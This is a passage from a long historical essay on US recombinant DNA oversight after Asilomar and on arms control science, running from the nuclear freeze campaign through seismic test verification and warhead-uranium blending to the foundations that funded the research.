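Some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to go much further. In April 1981 the RAC discussed a plan by Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, one of those organisers, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code of practice with no penalties. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, recalls in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that some people also seriously proposed abolishing the committee and its supporting office in these years.

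A working group of the RAC refused to make the guidelines voluntary. Baltimore then proposed a compromise, which the committee modified and published in December 1981. The compromise would have replaced the ban on certain experiments with warnings against copying toxin genes or giving organisms drug resistance they did not already have. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, offered an alternative that would keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still require advance approval for some experiments. In February 1982 the RAC chose Gottesman's version, 17 to 3.

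Walters thinks this middle course was sensible, because the committee could keep advising scientists while reassuring the public and politicians. But according to the foreword, the RAC had essentially finished the task foreseen for it at Asilomar by about 1982, and local institutions had taken over the little oversight that remained. Walters estimates that the whole episode delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most.

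Private companies remained outside the mandatory system. From January 1980 they could register experiments with NIH voluntarily, and the RAC reviewed large-scale production plans from firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly. That same month, Senator Stevenson introduced a bill to require anyone outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it. Several towns and the states of New York and Maryland had passed their own rules, but elsewhere companies could choose whether to take part in the voluntary NIH system.

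### The RAC finds a new job

The RAC lasted for almost four decades after 1981, largely because it took up human gene therapy. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to try to treat two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. He did this without permission, in Israel and Italy. An NIH inquiry found that the experiments had broken both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. NIH penalised Cline's existing grants and restricted new ones for three years, so the guidelines had some force even without a law.

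In November 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics published *Splicing Life*, a report on the genetic engineering of human beings. *Splicing Life* proposed, as one option, adapting the RAC to oversee such experiments. The RAC gradually accepted the task, and a working group under Walters wrote "The Points to Consider", a set of questions for researchers, in 1984 and 1985. Scientists at NIH carried out the first authorised transfer of genes into a patient in 1990.

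This work was valuable, and the RAC did it in public, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the same kinds of trial in private. But although the committee's name and meeting schedule stayed much the same, its subject had changed. It had once asked whether altered bacteria might escape and harm a city, and it now asked whether a particular patient should receive a particular gene. The second question does not follow naturally from the first, and answering it takes partly different skills.

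As the FDA gained expertise in gene therapy, the RAC began to look redundant. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish it in 1996, but the American Society for Microbiology and others objected. NIH published amended proposals that November in *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), and the committee survived but lost its power to approve trials. Three years later, the death of Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy participant in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, made public review of such trials seem important again.

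NIH ended the RAC's review of individual trials in 2019. In its notice, NIH said it wanted to streamline oversight and remove reports that duplicated those required elsewhere. The Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) replaced the RAC, with a remit covering emerging biotechnologies in general. NIH has since terminated NExTRAC too, ending the line of national committees that began the day after Asilomar, though the local committees still exist.

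### What biosafety committees do now

An institution with NIH funding for recombinant or synthetic DNA research must still follow the guidelines and register a biosafety committee with NIH. The committee reviews experiments before they start or, in lower-risk cases, receives notice of them. A few kinds of experiment also need NIH's approval. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists among them the deliberate transfer of drug resistance, one of the experiments that Berg and colleagues asked scientists to defer in 1974. Committees must also post their approved minutes online, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biological societies.

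These committees come closest to a permanent institution of anything created in the 1970s. A binding rule requires them, they have a continuing supply of work, and scientists can't begin many experiments without their approval. But the rule is a condition of grants, not a statute, and NIH enforces it gently. The Intercept (2022) reported that the agency's oversight arm had a reputation for timidity and usually settled problems through polite discussion. Jessica Tucker, a senior NIH official, told the publication, "We want to be cautious about when we use that stick", meaning the threat to terminate funding.

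Critics in the 1970s warned that an agency that funded research would be reluctant to police it. Walters thinks the arrangement worked reasonably well for recombinant DNA, partly because the early RAC was so open, but accepts that there are good theoretical arguments for separating funding from oversight. The Intercept's reporting provides some practical evidence for those arguments.

NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, contains a draft policy based on biological hazards in general. The policy would cover naturally occurring germs that cause human disease, as well as toxins, prions and most genetically modified organisms. Biosafety committees would keep at least two outside members, as they have since 1978, and could delegate lower-risk reviews to a single member or a small group. NIH accepted comments until 19 October.

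The draft would change the handling of accidents most. NIH (2026) compares the current and proposed rules. Institutions now have 30 days to report most significant problems, although they must report some exposures immediately, and the public can request the reports under freedom of information law. Under the draft, institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they knew of them, send a full report within 30 days, and eventually publish it on their websites. They would also have to publish reports of minor incidents, including reports that do not go to NIH.

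The draft applies to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. It only encourages others to comply, so drug companies without NIH funding could still choose not to. Legislators tried to close the same gap in 1977, and it matters more now than it did then. Walters cites NIH figures showing that industry's spending on health research rose from $6.2 billion in 1986 to $18.6 billion in 1995, overtaking federal spending, which rose from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion.

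### The return of prohibition

On 28 July 2026, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced a separate federal policy on the most dangerous experiments, the *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes him as calling it the government's first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. The policy bans federal support for the dangerous kind, which makes a germ more harmful or better at spreading, and adds independent review of other projects that might make biological agents more harmful.

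A new political campaign did much to bring about the ban. Salgado, writing for a conservative website, presents the ban as a response to the disputed theory that research of this kind caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists' reactions were mixed. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some who favoured tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would support.

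Political interest in laboratory accidents has revived, almost half a century after the recombinant DNA bills failed. It has led to new rules more quickly than to evidence about which rules would work.

### How often do laboratories have accidents?

The 1976 guidelines matched precautions to risks. Doing that well requires knowing both how dangerous an organism is and how reliably the precautions work when tired or hurried people use them. Researchers in the 1970s put most of their effort into studying the dangers of the organisms. Four decades later, there was still surprisingly little good evidence about how reliably people carried out the precautions.

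When Rocco Casagrande's consulting firm assessed the risks of gain-of-function research for the US government, so much basic information was missing that the firm could estimate only relative risks. It could say that one experiment was more dangerous than another, but not how likely either was to start an outbreak. Ritterson and Casagrande described this experience in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents* (2017) and stressed that, with funding, researchers could collect most of the missing data, for example by measuring how often laboratory workers make particular mistakes.

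Casagrande has suggested a budget of $10 million a year for biosafety research, which is less than 0.025% of the more than $40 billion NIH spends annually. The obstacle is probably that no funder regards the subject as its own, since the cost is so small. A study of how often gloves tear won't cure a disease, and a biosafety committee can approve an experiment without such a study by following the customary precautions.

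The shortage also affects other countries and routine laboratory work. The Biosafety Research Road Map, a project involving the World Health Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the British institute Chatham House, searched the literature on a series of pathogens for evidence to support common laboratory practices and found many gaps. Without such evidence, a laboratory may take too few precautions or spend scarce money on ones that do nothing.

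As a partial remedy, NIH's draft policy would establish a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center to collect and study incidents and near misses, with names removed. Institutions could report near misses in confidence, and NIH promises not to use those reports against them unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. If it goes ahead, the centre would give biosafety research a permanent home in the federal system, which it has lacked since the early 1980s. However, its data would come mostly from accidents that people notice and choose to report. Experiments are needed to find out how many accidents go unnoticed, or whether a different safety cabinet or training course would prevent them.

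### The questions that went elsewhere

Some of the original objections had little to do with laboratories. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records the biologist Robert Sinsheimer's argument that altered organisms would inevitably escape and that the process was irreversible. A government could stop the production of the pesticide DDT but could not make bacteria stop dividing. The philosopher Callahan asked whether scientists had to show that the research was harmless or the public had to show that it was harmful, and thought that society should lean towards caution when it did not know.

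NIH never settled Callahan's question in principle, but its practice changed. Under the 1976 rules, restrictions stayed strict until someone produced reassuring evidence. After the 1981 exemptions, anyone who wanted stricter rules for E. coli K-12 would have had to produce evidence of danger.

Sinsheimer's concern about the wider environment has been harder to resolve. Participants at Asilomar had asked how altered organisms would survive in nature. The work on K-12 answered this for one weakened bacterium, but it is little guide to a crop, fish or soil microbe designed to survive outdoors. NIH's 2026 draft covers only laboratory research and explicitly excludes field releases. It also lets research proceed under another federal agency's oversight where that agency has authority. Separate decisions about particular organisms have therefore replaced the general ecological question.

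Part of it survives in the draft's rules on gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread through a wild population because offspring inherit them more often than chance would predict. A committee reviewing work on organisms modified in this way would need an expert in ecological risk and would have to consider how an accidental release might affect other species. Ecologists might have asked for similar rules at Asilomar, but few were there.

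Oversight of recombinant DNA research continued to leave out biological weapons. In June 1982 the RAC considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop them, but decided against it because it judged the 1972 convention already broad enough. In 1975 the organisers of Asilomar had given much the same reason for leaving the subject out. This was a reasonable reading of the treaty, but prohibiting a weapon provides no information about how easy it has become to make.

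Deciding who should benefit from the technology was hardly a biosafety committee's job. Courts and legislators dealt with much of that question in 1980, when the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent living organisms made in the laboratory, and the Bayh-Dole Act encouraged universities to patent the results of federally funded research. Fredrickson, who had fought harder than most to keep politicians from restricting the science, came to worry that commerce had gained too much influence over it.

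## What did arms control scientists achieve as the freeze campaign declined?

Research on the hazards of recombinant DNA soon faded, but arms control research grew after the freeze campaign had peaked. Between 1986 and 1993, independent scientists did much of their best-known work on verifying nuclear agreements. By then, the freeze movement had been on the losing side of a presidential election and had lost most of its press coverage.

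### The freeze campaign

In 1979 several American peace groups were asking their own country to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who had just founded a small institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, thought they should ask the Soviet Union to stop as well. That December she told a meeting of activists that if they asked both countries, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

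Forsberg's *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. According to Santese's *The SDI* (2023), Forsberg reasoned that each side could already destroy the other many times over, and that new weapons accurate enough to hit the other side's missiles would make a nuclear war more likely. A freeze at existing levels would be a first step towards cuts. Forsberg also argued that each country could verify a freeze with the means it already had, and more easily than the complicated limits in earlier agreements. This argument has some merit, because under a complete halt a single new missile or test is a violation.

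Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then the general public, before entering electoral politics. Supporters in western Massachusetts dismayed the leaders by putting a freeze on the ballot early, in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. The campaign later set up its headquarters in St Louis, away from the East Coast peace groups, to appeal to the political mainstream.

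Many people joined the freeze campaign because of the Reagan administration's weapons programme and its officials' talk of fighting and winning a nuclear war. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in American history. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It passed in nine of the states, and the campaign counted 11.6 million votes in favour and 7.9 million against. Support averaged 72 per cent across five polls in 1983.

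Congress was less enthusiastic. Representative Edward Markey introduced a freeze resolution in February 1982, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced one in March. The resolution asked the superpowers to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, which was much weaker than asking for an immediate halt. The House rejected a freeze resolution that August by 204 votes to 202. It passed a diluted, non-binding one in May 1983, but according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, the following week. The Senate rejected the resolution later that year.

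The White House had meanwhile organised against the campaign through an interdepartmental group that planned speeches and lobbying. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start the movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union was directing it. He replied more effectively in March 1983 by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles, which he said would make nuclear weapons obsolete. Santese argues that Reagan borrowed the movement's language in the speech and calmed some of the fears that had drawn people to it. Freeze leaders found it hard to organise protests against a research project, and most of the argument about SDI took place among politicians and experts.

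In November 1984 Reagan beat Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, with 59 per cent of the vote and 49 states. Press coverage of the freeze campaign had dropped rapidly after 1983, and Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group. The merged organisation, now called Peace Action, still campaigns.

### Did the campaign win after all?

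Wittner, a historian of disarmament movements, thinks the freeze campaign largely achieved its goals. In Wittner's account, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s and had reduced their arsenals. Wittner attributes this partly to the campaign's pressure on Reagan. In April 1982, weeks after the freeze resolution reached the Senate, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told the secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner thinks the campaign and its European counterparts also influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, often met peace movement leaders and adopted several of their proposals, including a halt to Soviet testing.

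White House records support the first part of this. Maar quotes an April 1982 memo by William Clark, the national security adviser, suggesting that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security challenge. Santese shows that in May Reagan proposed talks on long-range weapons, partly to regain control of the debate.

Other historians, among them Paul Lettow, give more credit to Reagan, who they say had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to eliminate their arsenals, which is good evidence that Reagan meant it. Maar replies that Reagan relied on advisers who detested arms control, and that public pressure forced the administration to change course. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* accepts that Reagan was both sincere and trying to co-opt the movement, and calls the reasons for the movement's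 decline "possibly unknowable".

Physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, who took part in the events of the later 1980s, write in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026) that Gorbachev ended the Cold War by pursuing disarmament and freeing Eastern Europe. This made huge cuts in nuclear weapons possible, and they say that they and many others helped.

The campaign probably changed what Reagan said and hurried the administration into negotiations. The treaties that followed are harder to credit to the campaign, because by 1987 it had little influence left in Washington, while the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted a deal. Wittner's description of the outcome is also generous, because both countries went on fielding new missiles in the 1990s, including the American Trident II, and never signed the comprehensive freeze Forsberg had proposed.

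### How to tell a bomb from an earthquake

Testing had the longest history of argument over verification of the three things the freeze would have stopped. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, underwater and in space, but allowed them underground, partly because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban there. Monitors would have had to distinguish the shaking caused by underground tests from that of thousands of earthquakes every year.

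Explosions and earthquakes produce different waves. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, which makes strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. This produces much stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side, and stronger slow waves along the surface. Large compression waves with unusually small surface waves therefore suggest an explosion. Depth also helps seismologists tell the two apart, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anybody can drill.

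Small tests are harder to identify. Their surface waves may be too weak to measure thousands of kilometres away, and an unrelated earthquake can mask them. Higher frequencies help with both problems. Von Hippel and colleagues reproduce two traces that a Norwegian group of seismometers recorded on 14 September 1979. One, covering 1.2 to 3.2 hertz, shows a distant earthquake. The other, covering 3.2 to 5.2 hertz, shows a tall, narrow spike from a nuclear test in Kazakhstan with a yield of only about 500 tons of TNT. But high-frequency waves fade faster as they travel, so seismologists wanted stations inside the Soviet Union to detect the smallest tests.

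Opponents of a test ban also objected that a country could muffle its tests. A bomb in a tight hole crushes and cracks the rock around it and sends out a strong signal. In a large enough cavern, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls, so the rock flexes and springs back without breaking. Some said this could shrink the signal by a factor of 300. Each unit of seismic magnitude is a tenfold change in the size of the waves, so the reduction would be log₁₀ 300, or about 2.5 units. If the signal grew in proportion to the size of the bomb, a muffled 30-kiloton test would look like an ordinary test of a tenth of a kiloton.

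Von Hippel and colleagues call this figure exaggerated. In 1966 the United States exploded a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, or 1.8 magnitude units. Muffling also works less well at high frequencies, and larger bombs need larger caverns. Hiding a 30-kiloton test would mean secretly digging an enormous one. But a factor of 70 could still hide a very small test, and governments still worry about this. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to help detect muffled tests of the kind that China is alleged to be conducting in secret.

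### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests. Reagan did not join the moratorium, but several people had begun to think about how to monitor a joint one. Charles Archambeau, an American expert on detecting tests, designed clusters of seismic stations around the test sites for an international group of legislators. In Copenhagen that autumn, Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist close to Gorbachev, suggested that scientists set up a monitoring laboratory themselves. He said they could do it without anyone's permission and raise money from people worried about nuclear war.

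Velikhov already had American contacts. After the SDI speech in 1983, he had founded a committee of Soviet scientists, which asked American colleagues whether they still opposed missile defence. Frank von Hippel, chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, and Jeremy Stone, its director, answered that they did, and the two groups started visiting each other. These exchanges began while the House was still debating the freeze, but they didn't depend on the result.

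At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. Velikhov got government approval over the weekend and signed an agreement. On 9 July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan and began to set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They placed the permanent seismometers in holes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and chose instruments that could record high frequencies. Soviet seismologists made a return visit to Nevada two years later.

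The teams also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the rock beneath them carried seismic waves. These measurements mattered for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes that the treaty was stuck in the Senate under Reagan because of arguments over Soviet cheating. The rock under Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the rock under Semipalatinsk, so a formula based on Nevada tests made Soviet tests look bigger than they were. The two governments measured explosions at each other's sites in 1988, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

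Velikhov used the same openness to settle other disputes. In 1987 he took a group of Americans, including three members of Congress, to see a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the Reagan administration said violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The visitors concluded that it could not direct a battle against incoming missiles and was meant for early warning. But the treaty required early-warning radars to be on a country's borders, facing outwards, so the administration was right about the violation. The Soviet foreign minister admitted this two years later, and his government began to demolish the radar. In 1989 another group visited a laser site that a Pentagon publication had described as part of a secret Soviet version of SDI, and found only low-powered lasers.

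### From the stations to the test ban

The Kazakhstan stations had a quick effect in Congress. Markey and Christopher Paine, a congressional staff member who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House passed it in August 1986, a month after the seismologists arrived. The Senate took six more years, and in October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that imposed a moratorium and required the government to begin negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests.

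Hatfield was among the sponsors of the 1992 moratorium. He and Markey had introduced freeze resolutions a decade earlier, so some of the freeze campaign's allies in Congress were still working on one of its demands long after the campaign had stopped getting much news coverage.

It is hard to judge how much the seismologists contributed to the law. Their stations weakened the argument that the Soviet Union would never allow foreign instruments near its test sites, and the timing of the House vote suggests that this helped. But between that vote and the law, the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union broke up, so there was much less reason to develop new warheads. By 1992 the technical evidence had probably removed an objection that might otherwise have led wavering senators to vote no.

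Negotiators in Geneva produced the text of a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Their conference worked by consensus, but its talks ended that August without agreement, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear war. Supporters took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. President Clinton signed it two weeks later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

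The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. Its signatories have still built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network detects seismic waves, sound in the oceans and atmosphere, and traces of radioactive material. The treaty has given verification research permanent posts and a regular user.

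### Finding and counting warheads

A test ban does not eliminate existing warheads. Arms control treaties at the time mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are easier to see. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, for example, eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but did not require either country to destroy the warheads. A Reagan administration official told the Senate that verifying warhead destruction would be too intrusive. Von Hippel and Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, had set up a joint study group in 1987 to find out whether that was true.

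The Soviet scientists were especially worried about cruise missiles on American ships, which could reach Moscow from the seas around Europe. American negotiators refused to limit them, saying nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection. Cochran and Velikhov arranged to test this claim on a real weapon. With Gorbachev's support, Velikhov borrowed the *Slava*, a missile cruiser and the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet, for one day.

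On 5 July 1989 the ship carried a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launchers. Warheads contain small amounts of plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split by themselves and give off neutrons. A helicopter carrying a neutron detector picked these up from up to 70 metres away. American and Soviet physicists on board also measured the warhead's gamma rays, whose energies depend on the materials inside. Soviet physicists later disclosed that they had already flown the detector over American ships carrying nuclear weapons.

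The Black Sea experiment showed that the negotiators had been too pessimistic, at least about a weapon like this one. It did not show that inspectors could rule out a hidden warhead, because shielding stops neutrons and a warhead made only with uranium emits far fewer of them. No treaty adopted helicopter detection. The immediate need for it disappeared in 1991, when Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would remove such weapons from their ships, with no arrangement for checking. Later agreements gave neutron detectors a smaller role. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors could use them at close range to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was not a warhead.

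In 1990 von Hippel and Sagdeev edited a book of the study group's work, *Reversing the Arms Race*, which included a proposal for checking without intrusive inspection that a country had dismantled its warheads. Congress ordered the Department of Energy to study the question. The department did not dispute the method but doubted it would be worth using. Nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had, so inspectors might watch it dismantle thousands and still not know how many were left.

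Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, worked on part of that problem with a technique that became known as nuclear archaeology. Researchers examine a country's old reactors to estimate its total plutonium production. All Soviet plutonium and most American plutonium came from reactors built around blocks of graphite. In these reactors, some neutrons turn part of the uranium fuel into plutonium, while others alter traces of other elements in the graphite.

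If an isotope in a reactor absorbs neutrons with a cross-section σ, a measure of how readily it absorbs them, and nothing replaces it, the fraction left after a total neutron exposure Φ is about e^(−σΦ). An inspector who measures that fraction can calculate Φ. With samples from different parts of the reactor, the inspector can estimate all the plutonium it has made and compare that with the owner's declaration.

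Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested the technique and found it accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it. The likely obstacle is political, because a country has to declare its plutonium production and let inspectors into its reactors before they can use the technique to check the declaration. The technique also does not measure weapons uranium, which comes from enrichment plants, or show where the plutonium is now.

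In 1989 von Hippel, Sagdeev and Harold Feiveson founded *Science and Global Security*, a joint American and Soviet journal on the technical basis of arms control, which gave researchers somewhere to publish this work. Feiveson edited it for 20 years, and it is still published, long after the end of the freeze campaign and the Soviet Union. Researchers could use the journal to keep ideas such as nuclear archaeology in circulation, but they also needed salaries, many of which foundations paid.

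### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

The period's most successful idea came from an economic argument. From 1990 to 1993 Cochran, Paine, von Hippel and a Soviet diplomat, Sergei Kortunov, ran workshops with scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories on what to do with the material in surplus warheads. At the October 1991 workshop in Washington, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written a book on uranium markets, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy.

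Neff proposed that the Soviet Union sell the uranium from its surplus warheads as fuel. Weapons uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily, while most power stations use fuel with less than 5 per cent. Mixing weapons uranium with uranium that contains much less of this isotope produces reactor fuel that can't be used in a bomb. The Soviet economy was collapsing, and Neff feared that desperate workers might sell the uranium on the black market. Mikhailov liked the idea, and Neff publicised it in the *New York Times*. Clinton administration officials and Pete Domenici, a Republican senator, later supported it.

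Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, into reactor fuel and earned about $17 billion from it. American nuclear power stations got about half their fuel from this source over those two decades. The United States also paid for a secure store in Russia for plutonium from warheads. The Nunn–Lugar programme financed projects of this kind across the former Soviet Union.

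The uranium deal did not depend on a public campaign. It also avoided the problem that had stopped verified dismantlement, because the two countries did not have to agree on how many warheads Russia had left. Each ton of uranium that Russia blended down benefited both countries, regardless of what remained in storage. The deal could not have forced a reluctant government to disarm, but the Soviet government needed the money in 1991.

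### What still stands in late 2026

Most of the treaties that limited American and Russian weapons have ended. The agreements on testing have lasted better, although the most ambitious one has never entered into force.

| Agreement | What it covered | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests everywhere except underground | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | Ended when the United States withdrew in 2002 |
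| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | In force since 1990 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Land-based missiles of medium range | Ended when the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Uranium deal (1993) | 500 tons of Russian weapons uranium | Completed in 2013 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear explosions | Not in force |
| New START (2010) | Long-range American and Russian weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

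New START had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so inspections had stopped well before the treaty expired. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while they negotiated a new agreement. Trump's secretary of state wanted a "new era" of arms control that included China, but no negotiations have begun with Russia or China.

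The pause in testing has lasted longer. Von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with the 1996 test ban since 1998. But on 29 October 2025 Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that this might have meant explosions or only missile tests, and that other officials' statements did not clarify which. A week later, Putin said that Russia did not plan to abandon its obligations under the test ban but would respond if the United States or another party tested, according to a Russian news report, *Zakharova Expresses Alarm over US Preparations for Nuclear Tests* (Zakharova, 2026).

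Trump also accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Von Hippel and colleagues say the American government has offered no evidence of Russian tests and its seismic evidence about China is ambiguous. Seismologists are therefore again trying to interpret very small signals from a country that does not let outsiders near its test site.

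That might change. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported in October that the Trump administration was pressing for such visits. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a formula Reagan adopted in 1982, when the freeze was at its most popular. The Arms Control Association called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient", because the three countries already have a formal nuclear dialogue that has produced no tangible arms control results since 2010.

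## Who paid for arms control research after the campaign, and for which questions?

American foundations were paying for arms control research years before the freeze campaign, and their largest programme began as the campaign was losing public attention. In March 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for university research and teaching on the subject. Its president, McGeorge Bundy, had been President Kennedy's national security adviser. Bundy and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, worried that the experts of the Second World War generation would retire without successors.

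Ford gave Harvard $3 million, and Harvard opened a centre that supported more than 400 research fellows over the next 25 years. Ford also gave Cornell $400,000 for five years. It was therefore paying for posts and training, two of the signs of institutionalisation, before the freeze campaign began.

Foundations supported campaigners too. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, Ford and two Rockefeller foundations spent about $7 million building up anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982. The Ploughshares Fund, which started in 1981, has since given such groups more than $100 million.

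The MacArthur Foundation set up its programme on peace and security in 1984, the year Reagan was re-elected. Ruth Adams, a former editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, ran it for seven years and gave $133 million to 655 recipients, or about $19 million a year. Recipients ranged from Harvard and Cornell to Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. Adams also encouraged anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars to work on international security, so at first the money widened the range of questions the field studied.

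Some of the physicists MacArthur supported were also activists. Experts at Cornell criticised Reagan's missile defence programme as unworkable and dangerous, and joined colleagues at the University of Illinois to organise a boycott of it. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's top 20 departments had pledged not to work on the programme.

The number of foundations making grants in international security was already falling. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, a MacArthur vice president, of 75 in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The first drop came as the freeze campaign faded, but the larger one came as the Cold War ended. Meanwhile, MacArthur's spending made the field look healthier than it was, since more of the field now depended on a single donor.

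Ford withdrew from the field gradually. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, writes that by the 1990s Ford and the smaller W. Alton Jones Foundation saw few chances for charitable money to change nuclear policy. Persbo and Seyle date the two foundations' withdrawal to the 2000s. These accounts are compatible, because a foundation can lose confidence in a programme long before closing it. Geoffrey Wiseman managed Ford's peace and security grants after the Cold War, and the Wilson Center's *Interview with Geoffrey Wiseman* (2023) lists arms control and disarmament among the programme's three priorities.

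### Cornell's broken promise

Ford had foreseen that universities might lose interest when its grants ended. At Cornell it tried to prevent this by endowing the Peace Studies Program, which the chemist Franklin Long had founded in 1970. In 1978 Ford offered $500,000 on condition that Cornell added $250,000. Cornell also had to give the programme $30,000 a year on top of the endowment income, and to increase that sum as prices and the university's budget rose.

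If the $750,000 endowment earned 5 per cent, it would produce $37,500 a year, so the promised annual payment of $30,000 would almost double the programme's income. Cornell never paid it. Its president, Frank Rhodes, had also told Bundy that the university would look for more endowment. In 1983, after Judith Reppy of the Peace Studies Program discovered the commitment, a Cornell vice president drafted a memo admitting that the university had not looked for more endowment and might be "delinquent". Later appeals to administrators, including one in 2016, also failed.

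Ford could have tried to enforce the agreement, perhaps by demanding its money back. But by the 1990s it had turned to other causes, and the people who remember such agreements eventually leave. The $30,000 a year would be worth nearly $150,000 in 2025 money, which is a large sum for a small research programme, though trivial for Cornell.

The endowment did some good. The programme still exists, now under Reppy's name, and its weekly seminar has run since the first Ford grant. Money Cornell already held for the programme was much safer than money it had promised to find every year.

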